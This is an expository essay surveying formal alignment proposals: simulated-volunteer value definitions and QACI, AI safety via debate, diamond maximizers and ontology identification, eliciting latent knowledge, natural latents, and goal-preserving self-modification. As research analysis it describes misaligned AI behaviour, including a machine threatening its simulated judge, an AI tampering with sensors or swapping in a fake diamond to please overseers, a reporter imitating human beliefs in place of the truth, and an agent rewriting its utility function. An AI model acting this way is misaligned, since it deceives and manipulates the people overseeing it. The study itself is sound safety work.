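A volunteer in a sealed room communicates only through a screen and a keyboard, while a recorder stores everything that goes in and out. Brain scans could add to this data. The computer then searches for the simplest program that reproduces what she typed. This is Solomonoff's method applied to a person, so a large enough computer could finish a capped version of the search.

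Next, the programmers describe a setting for the simulated volunteer. They connect her to a simulated computer with no limits on speed or memory and give her centuries to think. She can run any program, build herself a pleasant place to live, and create copies of herself or simulations of other people to work with. When she finishes, she types an answer, which the real machine uses as its utility function. In another version, she uses her computer to work out what the real machine does and then gives a single number, which the machine tries to make as high as it can.

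This definition avoids the problem of separating what people want from the mistakes they make. A machine that imitates the doctor who prescribes the worse drug will prescribe it too, but a simulated doctor with a thousand years and a perfect laboratory would probably find out that the other drug works better and change her mind. The definition doesn't use Armstrong and Mindermann's planner and reward. It needs only an accurate imitation of the person, which Christiano's lookup table made easy. It does make the normative assumption that the machine should pursue whatever this person concludes in this setting.

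*Indirect decision theory* proposes extending this method beyond values by having the simulated person judge actions instead of worlds. She can then also work out how the machine should form beliefs and what it means for an action to bring about an outcome, so nobody has to settle these questions in advance. Christiano argued that her reflection only needs to be as wise as the machine, since consequences the machine cannot foresee will not affect its choice. He was less sure that advanced AI systems would work by comparing actions at all.

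Christiano described the 2012 proposal as, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without caveats. Hand-written goals such as maximising happiness fail even this weak standard. He did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Whether the shortest program is the person

The search returns the shortest program that fits the record, which may not be a model of the volunteer. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described several ways this can go wrong. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best explanation of the record will essentially be the whole universe, plus directions for finding the record in it. Suppose the laws of physics and the starting conditions take 5,000 bits, the directions take 1,000, and a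 direct description of the volunteer's brain takes a trillion. The universal prior then favours the universe over the brain by a factor of 2 to the power of almost a trillion. If chance events shaped the volunteer, the program describing the universe must also include their results, which reduces its advantage.

Simulating the volunteer along with everything else can go wrong, because the simulation has to respond to messages that the real volunteer never received. A program that ignored its input and printed whatever the real keyboard sent would match the record perfectly. After the recording ended, it would print whatever the keyboard sent next, which might be nonsense from someone cleaning the keys. A longer recording would not exclude this program, because it fits a recording of any length.

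Worse, the volunteer's world might be a simulation on somebody else's computer. Beings with far greater resources could foresee the experiment, change what she sees, and decide the result without her noticing. An agent that realises others are trying to predict it could also change its behaviour to influence them. Christiano acknowledged that a different measure of simplicity might solve individual problems like these, but he saw no ready general solution.

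The programmers could instead search only among programs that resemble a brain. They would then have to decide what a model of a brain should include, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that this decision is ethical. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But being able to go hungry is also part of why people feel for others who suffer.

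Small errors in the model may matter less. In a reply to the question *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano points out that a slightly wrong model of a brain soon makes bad predictions, so observations quickly rule it out. This works for errors that show up in the record, but Solomonoff's bound relies on the predictor seeing the right answer after every guess. Once the simulated volunteer begins her centuries of reflection, there is no real volunteer doing the same, so no observations can correct the model if it drifts away from the real person.

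### Centuries alone with a computer

Even a perfect copy of the volunteer might change in ways that she would reject today. A person locked up for life to answer one moral question could become resentful or ill, and might give a wrong answer out of spite. Her unlimited computer can provide company and comfort, but she could also use it to surround herself with pleasures and put off the question forever. She would soon work out that her situation was hypothetical, which could change how much she thinks hypothetical people matter. If her values are partly selfish, she might direct the machine to benefit her simulated self rather than anyone outside. She might also refuse to do some of the most useful research, since a decent person would hesitate to re-run the Earth's history with all its suffering.

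With unlimited computing power, the programmers could run a million copies of the volunteer from slightly different starting points and compare their answers. Wide disagreement would show that the answers depend on those small differences. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the copies might have found what she really values, or isolation might have affected them all in the same way.

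*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers the more hopeful possibility that the best values stand out so clearly that almost anyone with enough time to think would eventually move toward them. The post considers this possible but too uncertain to bet the future on, and warns that a machine optimising a slightly wrong utility function could produce a very different world.

The setting would be less strange if the person stayed in the real world. The machine would work out what she would want for her own near future if it protected her while she thought. She could pass the decision to a slightly later and wiser version of herself, who could do the same. Each version would live a fairly ordinary life and wouldn't need to know that the machine's goal depended on her. But one of these versions might notice that she exists only because the machine made a mistake early on. She would have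 a reason to keep quiet, because correcting the mistake would mean choosing a future without her.

### The machine's influence on its judge

A machine with a goal of this kind has a reason to influence the simulated volunteer who defines that goal. It might do so without sending her any signal, which decision theorists call acausal influence. If she uses her computer to predict the machine, the machine's policy affects what she sees. It could adopt a policy of treating the real world well if she returns the highest number and badly if she doesn't, and she would then have to decide whether to give in.

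Keeping everything about the machine out of the simulation does not guarantee protection, because a simulated person with unlimited computing power can simulate the machine herself. She has a good reason to, since watching how it reasons would show her what it would do with her answer. She could protect herself by finishing a complete utility function before examining any machine that might use it. Nobody outside the simulation could enforce that order, though a careful person might well follow it.

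A real machine also could not run the definition, so it would have to guess the result. Suppose the programmers replace the volunteer's data with a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. They add an instruction to recover the data by trying every possibility. If the code is long enough to single out the right data, an unlimited computer will arrive at the same goal as before. But a real machine would learn nothing from the definition, not even that the volunteer disapproves of torture. It could ask people about torture, but then their answers would guide it, and the definition would add little.

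### Files in place of people

Leake and Persson write out a later proposal of this type in full in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. They developed QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") at Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* sets a standard close to Soares's question, which is that a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power should take desirable actions when given the goal. The next task is to design a limited AI that does well enough.

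The QACI definition refers to two computer files. Somebody saves a question file, a person works for a while, and the person saves an answer file. The definition specifies what the answer file would have contained if the question file had been different. Simplified a little, a computer could evaluate it like this:

1. Go through the possible universes and run each one forward from its start.
2. Look for the question file, using pairs of programs. One program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts a different file of the same length in its place. Simple, fast pairs get more weight.
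3. Insert the new question and run the altered world forward.
4. Find the answer file in that future and read it.

Two large records, one from before the question and one from after it, help identify the right universe and moment. Each answer also carries a signature computed from both the answer and the question, so that the search can detect it.

The first question is something like "return a good scoring of actions". The answer has to be a piece of mathematics, which can call the whole procedure again with new questions. A person who needs more time can therefore pass her notes on to another interval. This makes a long reflection possible without anyone living through centuries of it, but every handover has to preserve the notes. If an interval lasts a week, a thousand years of reflection takes about 52,000 of them. If one handover in 10,000 goes wrong and nobody notices, the chance that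 all of them succeed is about half of one percent. Running each interval several times and comparing the answers would improve the odds if the errors were independent.

Orthogonal's researchers think that a file is an easier target than a physical substance like diamond, because a string of bits depends less on the details of physics. Chance copies aren't a concern, since two random 1,000-bit strings match about once in 10^301 attempts. Deliberate copies are a bigger problem. Leake and Persson worry that attackers could hijack the search by generating their own copies of the file, so they make the search prefer the copies closest in time. This responds to the kind of hijacking that Christiano described in 2011, but they offer no proof that it works. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, says that the step for extracting a file would return "garbage" from the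 immense majority of other worlds. It relies on the hope that the cases that work will outweigh the noise.

One critic of Orthogonal's plan objected that his own morality depends on fuzzy pattern recognition that no simple formula could capture. QACI's formula only has to identify a person who can do that recognising, so the objection applies only to a formula that describes values directly. Another critic asked to see the method applied first to easier problems, such as maximising diamonds. Orthogonal replied that maximising diamonds is actually harder, and that a weaker system could use QACI to produce something modest, like written advice, because QACI scores actions. The request still seems fair, because nobody can run the definition to check it, and a mistake in it would be easy to miss.

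### Debate before a limited judge

Debate keeps the human judge in the real world and gives the computing power to the AIs that try to convince her. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs take turns making statements until a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped one statement earlier might have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

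The main theoretical result is that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. A polynomial-time judge's working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE contains many problems that such a judge could not solve alone.

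Chess illustrates the idea behind the proof. Shannon's machine has to search the whole game tree to find out which side wins from a position. If two perfect players play the game out instead, the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see who won. If a game lasts 100 moves with two choices at each, the tree has about 10^30 lines, and the judge reads one of them. One line is enough because the loser, playing perfectly, would have chosen a winning line if there had been one. Any PSPACE problem can be turned into a game of this kind that is short enough for the judge to follow.

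The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of times she has to look something up in the transcript grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20.

In these proofs, the judge is a procedure that always applies the right rule correctly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls the comparison with PSPACE a "promising analogy", but it is weakest on this point. Irving and colleagues note that if the judge can rank any two holiday destinations, a two-round debate is enough to find the best one, because the second AI wins if it can name a place the judge prefers to the first AI's choice. With 1,000 destinations, the judge makes one comparison, whereas finding the best one herself by keeping the winner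 each time would take 999. But if she prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Crete, and Crete to Alaska, none of the three is best and whichever AI speaks second can win. And if she always prefers the place with the better photographs, perfect debaters will lead her to the place with the best photographs, even if another would make a better holiday. Unlimited computing power makes debate better at finding the answer the judge will accept, which is the right answer only if her judgement is sound.

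Optimal play can also require more computing power than real debaters have. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) discusses debates in which one AI splits a question into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge. The first AI may be able to split the question so that only one claim is false and neither side can feasibly find it. The paper calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, and one example is testing whether a number is prime.

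Suppose the first AI falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and supports this with a million claims of the form "no number in this range divides it". The second AI can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. If only one of the ranges contains a factor, a random challenge will find the false claim one time in a million. With unlimited computing power, the second AI would factor the number and point to the false claim.

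Obfuscation is a difficulty that comes from limited computing power, and prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, is meant for debaters with that limit. The second AI gives each claim a probability instead of choosing one to attack. In the prime number example, it could give every claim a one-in-a-million chance of being false. The first AI would then have to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, which it cannot do if it doesn't know where the factor is either. The proof uses computational indistinguishability, meaning that no feasible calculation can tell two cases apart. If the first AI obfuscates again in the next round, the second AI's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims. Even if this happens for every claim, the errors add up to at most 1/q. The guarantee also assumes stability, which roughly excludes arguments whose conclusions depend on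 very small changes in the probabilities.

### What somebody still has to supply

These schemes turn much of value specification into computation. Nobody has to write out a description of human values or anticipate every case, as long as somebody can judge cases well when they come up. In his reply on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano says we should not use a model of a mind or ordinary language to spell out values directly. We should use them only to support an instruction such as doing whatever people want, and asking them when the time comes, which he considers a much less fragile target.

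Somebody still has to make a few choices that computing power can't settle: the volunteer, the data that identify her, her surroundings and the point at which her answer counts. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that this approach replaces the question of what is right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which people have no useful intuitions. The post favors Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which draws on many people instead of one, but somebody would then have to decide how to combine their conclusions. Leake and Persson face a similar choice when their search returns several scorings of actions. They leave open whether to average them or to use a bargaining rule that makes it harder for some to threaten others.

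The volunteer could make some of these choices herself. She might decide that her surroundings were making her careless, design better ones, and hand the question over to a wiser group. A moderately good starting point could therefore lead to a very good result. But she has to be able to recognise an improvement, and if her judgement were bad enough, she would hand over to somebody worse. Nobody knows how good her judgement has to be. Running the simulation with different volunteers would show which of them end up agreeing, but somebody would still have to judge whether their conclusion was good.

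## Pointing at a thing in the machine's model of the world

A goal can be simple to state but hard to give to a machine. Soares gives the example of programming a Jupiter-sized computer to fill the universe with diamond. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, specifies this example more fully.

The entry defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (shared electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state. A one-carat stone contains about 10^22 carbon atoms, so it adds about 10^22 atom-years to the score for each year it exists.

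With this goal, nobody has to weigh freedom against happiness. The definition also leaves little room for a strange outcome that scores highly without containing anything we would call diamond. But the computer is part of the universe it is supposed to fill, so the program would still have to avoid wrecking itself, build successors with the same goal, and deal with other agents that can predict it. An easier version removes these difficulties too. The program runs on a hypercomputer outside the world, as in Hutter's setting, and no other agent tries to predict it. (A large finite computer would be enough to raise the same problem.)

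Yudkowsky thought it plausible that one main difficulty remains in the easier version, and the task was still unsolved. He calls this difficulty ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing, and the problem is to link a goal to a machine's ontology without knowing in advance what that ontology will look like. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives two reasons this is hard. We may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since something unknown may lie beneath quarks. Even if we did know, we might not be able to find diamond inside the machine's model.

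Jacob Cannell, commenting on MIRI's post, doubted that choosing diamond makes the task much simpler. He argued that a diamond is a pattern in a human mind and depends on that mind's model of the world. A researcher would therefore have to transfer a large part of her own model into the machine, and if she could do that, she might as well give it a better goal. Yudkowsky would agree with much of this, because he uses diamond to show that the difficulty remains even when the goal is simple.

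### Programs that nobody can read

According to Soares, a diamond-making agent has to build a model of the world, predict the outcome of each plan, and rank the outcomes by how much diamond they contain. AIXI does the first two with its mixture of programs. Ranking is also easy for AIXI, because it ranks outcomes by reward and the programmers know where in each program's output the reward appears.

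The program that best predicts a webcam's video may well simulate every atom in the room, but its output doesn't identify diamond, and the programmers know only the format of that output. One program might store a list of atoms with three coordinates each, while another might store the same room as a set of waves. Both could output identical video, but a function that counts diamonds correctly in the first program's memory would return nonsense from the second's. In Yudkowsky's most extreme case, the best program simulates another universe, where a civilisation has started predicting the webcam's video. To count our diamonds, the function would have to find that civilisation and read its thoughts, which would work only if they included an estimate of how much diamond we have.

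With unlimited computing power, the agent could run every program, and the programmers could try every possible counting function on each one. But they could not tell which function was counting diamonds. They could instead score the agent on the video from its camera, but the agent could then put a film of diamonds in front of the lens, as it could with Wyeth and Hutter's utility function.

None of this proves that the task is impossible. Soares suggested that the missing piece was a way to build models that a program can still inspect as the agent learns.

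### An agent that believes only in atoms

One way to make the models readable is to restrict the agent to models in a format the programmers have chosen. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes made of indivisible, classical atoms, rather than all programs. Each universe contains the agent's computer, and a fixed rule turns the simulated light that reaches the webcam into video. Each atom has an entry with a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can then write the goal in a line or two, as the number of type 6 entries whose lists contain exactly four other type 6 entries.

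Suppose the programmers run this agent in our universe and it sees experiments that reveal atomic nuclei. None of its hypotheses includes nuclei. The simplest hypothesis that fits what it sees is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the output to the webcam. Under this hypothesis, a diamond in the laboratory is only data inside the computer, so the agent doesn't count it as diamond. The agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the classical universe outside the computer, and Yudkowsky says it is not obvious what the agent would do.

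Adding nuclear physics to the agent's hypotheses does not help if the goal stays the same. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that atoms have nuclei. A universe described in terms of protons has no entries of type 6, so the utility function gives it zero whatever happens there. Plan A would make a tonne of diamond if nuclear physics is right, but its expected value is zero. Plan B would make one gram if the giant classical computer exists, so its expected value is a millionth of a gram, and the agent chooses it.

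A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and start counting those. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding. An agent would need it well before discovering new physics, because it may also change its model when it finds a more efficient way to represent the same facts.

Rebinding can require a decision about what the goal was for. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. A programmer in 1900 could have described carbon by its weight, twelve times that of hydrogen, or by the bonds it forms. As far as chemists could then tell, both descriptions picked out the same atoms, but carbon-14 fits only the one based on bonds. Arbital's definition includes carbon-14 by allowing any number of neutrons, but writing that definition required knowing about neutrons. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a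 person. Once we know that minds have parts, we have to decide how much to value something that has some but not all of a person's parts, and the old concept of a person does not determine the answer.

The agent could ask its programmers about such cases. But it would have to find them first, and if its goal described programmers as things made of classical atoms, it would have the same problem with them as with diamonds.

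### Translating a goal between two models

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for rebinding. This seems slightly overstated, since Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) gave one for a limited class of models in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

His models have a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action *x*, the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the previous state, and the matrix Tˣ contains these probabilities. The matrix A contains the probability of each thing the agent might sense in each new state. The old model has the subscript 0 and the new one has the subscript 1.

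The translation is a matrix φ that turns each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. A second matrix, φ⁻¹, translates in the other direction, although it need not be an exact inverse. The method chooses both matrices to minimise

$$\sum_{x} D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_{x} D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

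Here D is the relative entropy from the proof of Solomonoff's bound, added up over the columns of the matrices, and it is zero when two matrices agree. The first term checks whether the old model can stand in for the new one. It translates a new state into the old model, applies the action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The second term makes the same comparison for what the agent senses, and the last two terms reverse the roles of the models. (The printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the sensor terms, which contradicts de Blanc's explanation of them, so the version here follows the explanation.)

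De Blanc tried the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A simple search found the translation in the first two columns of this table. The last column shows what the same translation would do to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

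| New place | Old place | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end stays the right end, as one would hope. For the other goal, the method gives the middle place half the value. This is a decision like the one about carbon-14, because nothing in the old goal implies that number, and a person might just as reasonably have given the middle place all of the value or none.

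De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that it would be too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors, actions and time steps stay the same. Unlimited computing power would solve the speed problem and keep the search from stopping at solutions that are not the best, but it would not help when the formula gives two translations the same score. Suppose both models contain a sealed case that holds either a diamond or a glass copy, and the agent can keep or destroy the case but can never look inside. Swapping diamond and glass in the translation leaves every term in the formula unchanged. An agent that valued diamonds and disliked fakes could therefore destroy a case that almost certainly held a diamond.

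The method also needs an old model that the programmers understand and have already attached a goal to. AIXI-atomic has one, but a system that learns its first model from data does not.

### Teaching by example

Programmers who cannot read the machine's model could show the machine labelled examples and let it work out which category they mean. Suppose that "diamond" takes 700 bits to describe in the model's terms and "what the camera shows as diamond" takes 500. The universal prior favours the second category by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60. If the programmers label a million ordinary scenes and both categories fit every label, the odds are still 2^200 to 1 in favour of the second.

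Scenes on which the categories disagree are far more informative. Suppose the camera shows a good photograph of a diamond and the label is "no diamond". If labels are never wrong, this one scene eliminates the camera category. If 1% of labels are wrong, the scene shifts the odds by a factor of 99, and 31 such scenes outweigh the 200 bits. But this works only if the labeller knows about the photograph. A third category, "what the labeller takes for diamond", matches every label she will ever give, including the mistaken ones, so more computing power would not produce a label that separates it from diamond.

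This is the central problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor works out what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others produce the same video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the video. The plan is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People provide the training answers for cases simple enough for them to be sure.

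Two very different reporters would answer all of these correctly. ARC calls them the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond and puts them into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. They give different answers only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, and the training data don't include those cases. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

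A preference for simplicity favours the direct translator only if the predictor's concepts are close enough to ours. The human simulator needs a whole model of how a person thinks, but the size of that model is fixed. The direct translator only has to locate a few concepts, but the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. Suppose the human simulator takes a million bits, and each layer between our concepts and the predictor's (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields) adds 300,000 bits to the translation. With three layers, the direct translator is shorter by 100,000 bits, and with four it is longer by 200,000.

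Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can imagine a single case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, which is weaker than showing that it would fail in practice. They considered penalising reporters that take a long time to answer, since the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work while the human simulator has to work through a person's beliefs again. They found this more promising and left open whether it works. They did find a counterexample to a variant that also discourages waiting for the predicted video. In it, a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. The reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before the predictor has computed whether it is, so to answer sooner it reports that the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research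 Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

Part of the difficulty comes from limited computing power, because ARC wants a solution that adds little to the computing power needed to train the AI. One of its ideas is to have AI assistants teach people everything the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues object that doing science in a way people can follow may take far more computing than training the predictor did. Unlimited computing power removes this objection but not a second one, which is that the model of the world that predicts best might have no part corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted that model could then use it to label nothing except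 the video. The report suggests that people with such a model and enough time might recognise the right correspondence when they saw it. ARC would like a description of how they would recognise it, even if the procedure would take too long to run, which is very close to the kind of answer Soares was asking for. *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, describes its core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

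Experiments on existing systems give some grounds for optimism. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas, to the models' internal activity. The probes usually recovered the right answer even when the model's output was wrong, especially in the middle layers of the network. This shows that a network can keep the truth in a readable form while its output is false. But the researchers had introduced the errors themselves and knew the right answers, so they did not have to contend with a predictor that lacks our concepts or with facts that no person could check.

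### What a goal refers to

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth asks what a person's goal refers to in the first place, whereas in the vault the diamond exists and the only question is how to find it in the model. He models the person as an ideal reasoner who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which removes the biases that troubled Armstrong and Mindermann. Her model contains some variables she observes and many she infers, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. Nearly everything she values is one of these inferred variables, which statisticians call latent variables.

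She also values the actual state of these things, not just her estimate of it. She wants people she will never meet to be happy, and an illusion of their happiness would not satisfy her. Wentworth points out that this creates a difficulty if she cares about ghosts, because she wants them to actually be happy but nothing in the world corresponds to that part of her model.

If a machine built to help her uses her model of the world, its predictions will be as bad as hers. If it uses a better model, the things she values may not appear in it. Asking her to rank pictures of possible worlds does not solve the problem either. She would rank a world lower if she saw mass graves in its news, so a machine that learned from her rankings might infer that she wants atrocities kept out of the news rather than prevented.

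Wentworth concludes that the conceptual difficulty lies in the pointers, not the values. His model only partly supports this. If her choices never affect some stranger, the machine cannot learn from them how much she cares about him, even if it understands exactly which person she has in mind. The machine could work out what she would want if she learned that there are no ghosts, but only if it knew why she cared about them, which is also a question about her values.

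He does think that many latent variables have a counterpart in the world. The concept of a tree refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you something about the others. An alien with a very different model could notice the same pattern, because noticing it improves predictions.

### Whether an agent has one true model

A commenter under MIRI's post thought the problem came from imagining an agent with too much computing power. Only an agent like AIXI, which can derive everything from a single model at the lowest level of physics, could discover that its one true model contains no carbon. Any real system, the commenter argued, has to switch between models. It uses a model of wings to design an aircraft and a model of atoms to do chemistry, and it uses a detailed model only when the extra accuracy justifies the extra computation. It also builds the detailed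 model to serve goals it already has at a higher level. On this view, asking what happens when carbon disappears from the true model makes no sense, and researchers should instead ask how to ensure that the right arrangement of particles in the detailed model corresponds to "carbon" in the coarser one, and that the goal keeps using the coarser concept. The commenter expected machine-learning researchers to solve this anyway, because no general AI could work without it.

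Soares and Yudkowsky accept much of this description. Soares wrote that people reason outwards from the middle, starting with rocks and other people and adding atoms later, and that nobody knew how to formalise this. In reply to related comments by Cannell, he said he would happily accept a method that relied heavily on statistics, and that an agent with too much computing power can always leave some unused. He compared the situation to the expert systems of the 1970s, which used collections of hand-written rules. Their designers could have called the world too messy for theory, but Judea Pearl and others then replaced many of the rules with probabilistic graphical models, which show how variables depend on one another. Cannell answered that this had happened in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced expert systems in most others.

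The objection is strong against AIXI-atomic, whose troubles depend on having only one level of description, but weaker as a reason to think the problem will solve itself. A useful system does need reliable links between its levels, since it would make bad predictions if its concept of diamond had nothing to do with the behaviour of carbon. But it can predict well whichever concept its goal uses. The AI in ARC's vault may represent the diamond, the fake and the camera accurately on every level and still choose its actions by how the video looks. The commenter's new version of the question includes the requirement that the goal use the right concept, and this is the part that ordinary progress in AI seems least likely to provide by accident.

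### Concepts that different learners share

If any good model of the world had to contain something like our concept of diamond, finding it would be much easier. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when one agent can be sure that another has the information in the first agent's concepts. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Both explanations must be complete, meaning that once you know the latent variable's value, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the other.

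Suppose somebody cuts a coloured card in half, and each half has its own random scratches. Alice's latent variable is the card's colour, which explains everything the halves have in common and can be learned from either half. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both of these properties a natural latent. Bob's variable might be the colour together with the number of scratches on the left half. It also explains everything the halves have in common, but includes an unnecessary detail. Bob can compute Alice's variable from his, but Alice can't reliably compute Bob's from hers, because the colour doesn't reveal the number of scratches.

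The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever complete explanation he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If each half reveals Alice's variable by itself, the halves share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's. For the other direction, Bob is allowed to use the left half as his latent variable, because once you know the left half, the right half adds no information about it. He could also use the right half. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each half must determine her variable.

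Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. A more physical example is the temperature of a gas, which you can learn from any sizeable piece of it. Once you know the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one piece are almost no help in predicting those in a distant piece.

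The theorem holds only if the agents agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and if both explanations are complete. Some pairs of variables have no natural latent, even approximately. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The claim that very different minds will use the same concepts is a conjecture, for which Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how two parts are related, so a system with limited room for information should tend to use it. They also point out that children learn new words from a few examples, and that separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. The argument from limited room fits the commenter's view that real agents differ from AIXI in a helpful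 way. An agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need to save room, so this argument gives no reason to expect it to have a tidy concept of diamond.

Diamond looks like a good candidate for a natural latent, since any piece of the crystal reveals how its atoms are arranged. But the theorem applies to it only if the agents already agree on predictions about pieces of crystal. If they share only video, the theorem gives them much less, because an exact natural latent over two pieces of video must be computable from either piece alone. It therefore has the same value whether the camera is filming a diamond or a perfect fake, so it cannot be the concept the vault's owner cares about.

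The worked examples are far from human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that the research keeps using gases, dogs, biased coins and trees, and rarely considers friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes testing the mathematics on a wider list that includes balls, one particular dog, monogamy and consciousness, but does not work through these cases. One reader suggested adding chairs. Stools, office chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common physically, but we group them together because one person can sit on each, so a machine with no use for sitting might never need the concept.

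## Changing one's own program while keeping one's goals

Even if programmers gave a machine a good goal and linked it to the right things in the machine's model of the world, the machine could still lose that goal by changing itself. A machine that writes programs well can rewrite its own program or build a more capable successor to take over its work. Soares and Fallenstein think people are more likely to design a system that later becomes superintelligent, or creates a system that is, than to design a superintelligent system directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system evaluates its successors.

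A machine that is part of the world it acts on needs both a reason to keep its goal when it changes its own program and a way to tell whether a given successor would pursue that goal. AIXI never has to make this judgement, because its program runs outside the world it acts on.

### Whether an agent would change its own goal

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any intelligent system would protect its goal, since the goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system pursue it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it values the future. In their model, every action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any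 change at any time, which overstates what a real machine could do.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that it earns 0.5 per step by playing properly and would earn 0.1 per step, by its original standard, once it stopped caring about the game. Each step counts for 10% less than the one before. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which would value the change as follows:

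| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, as if its present policy will go on choosing | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, with whatever policy it will really have | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such a change, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal.

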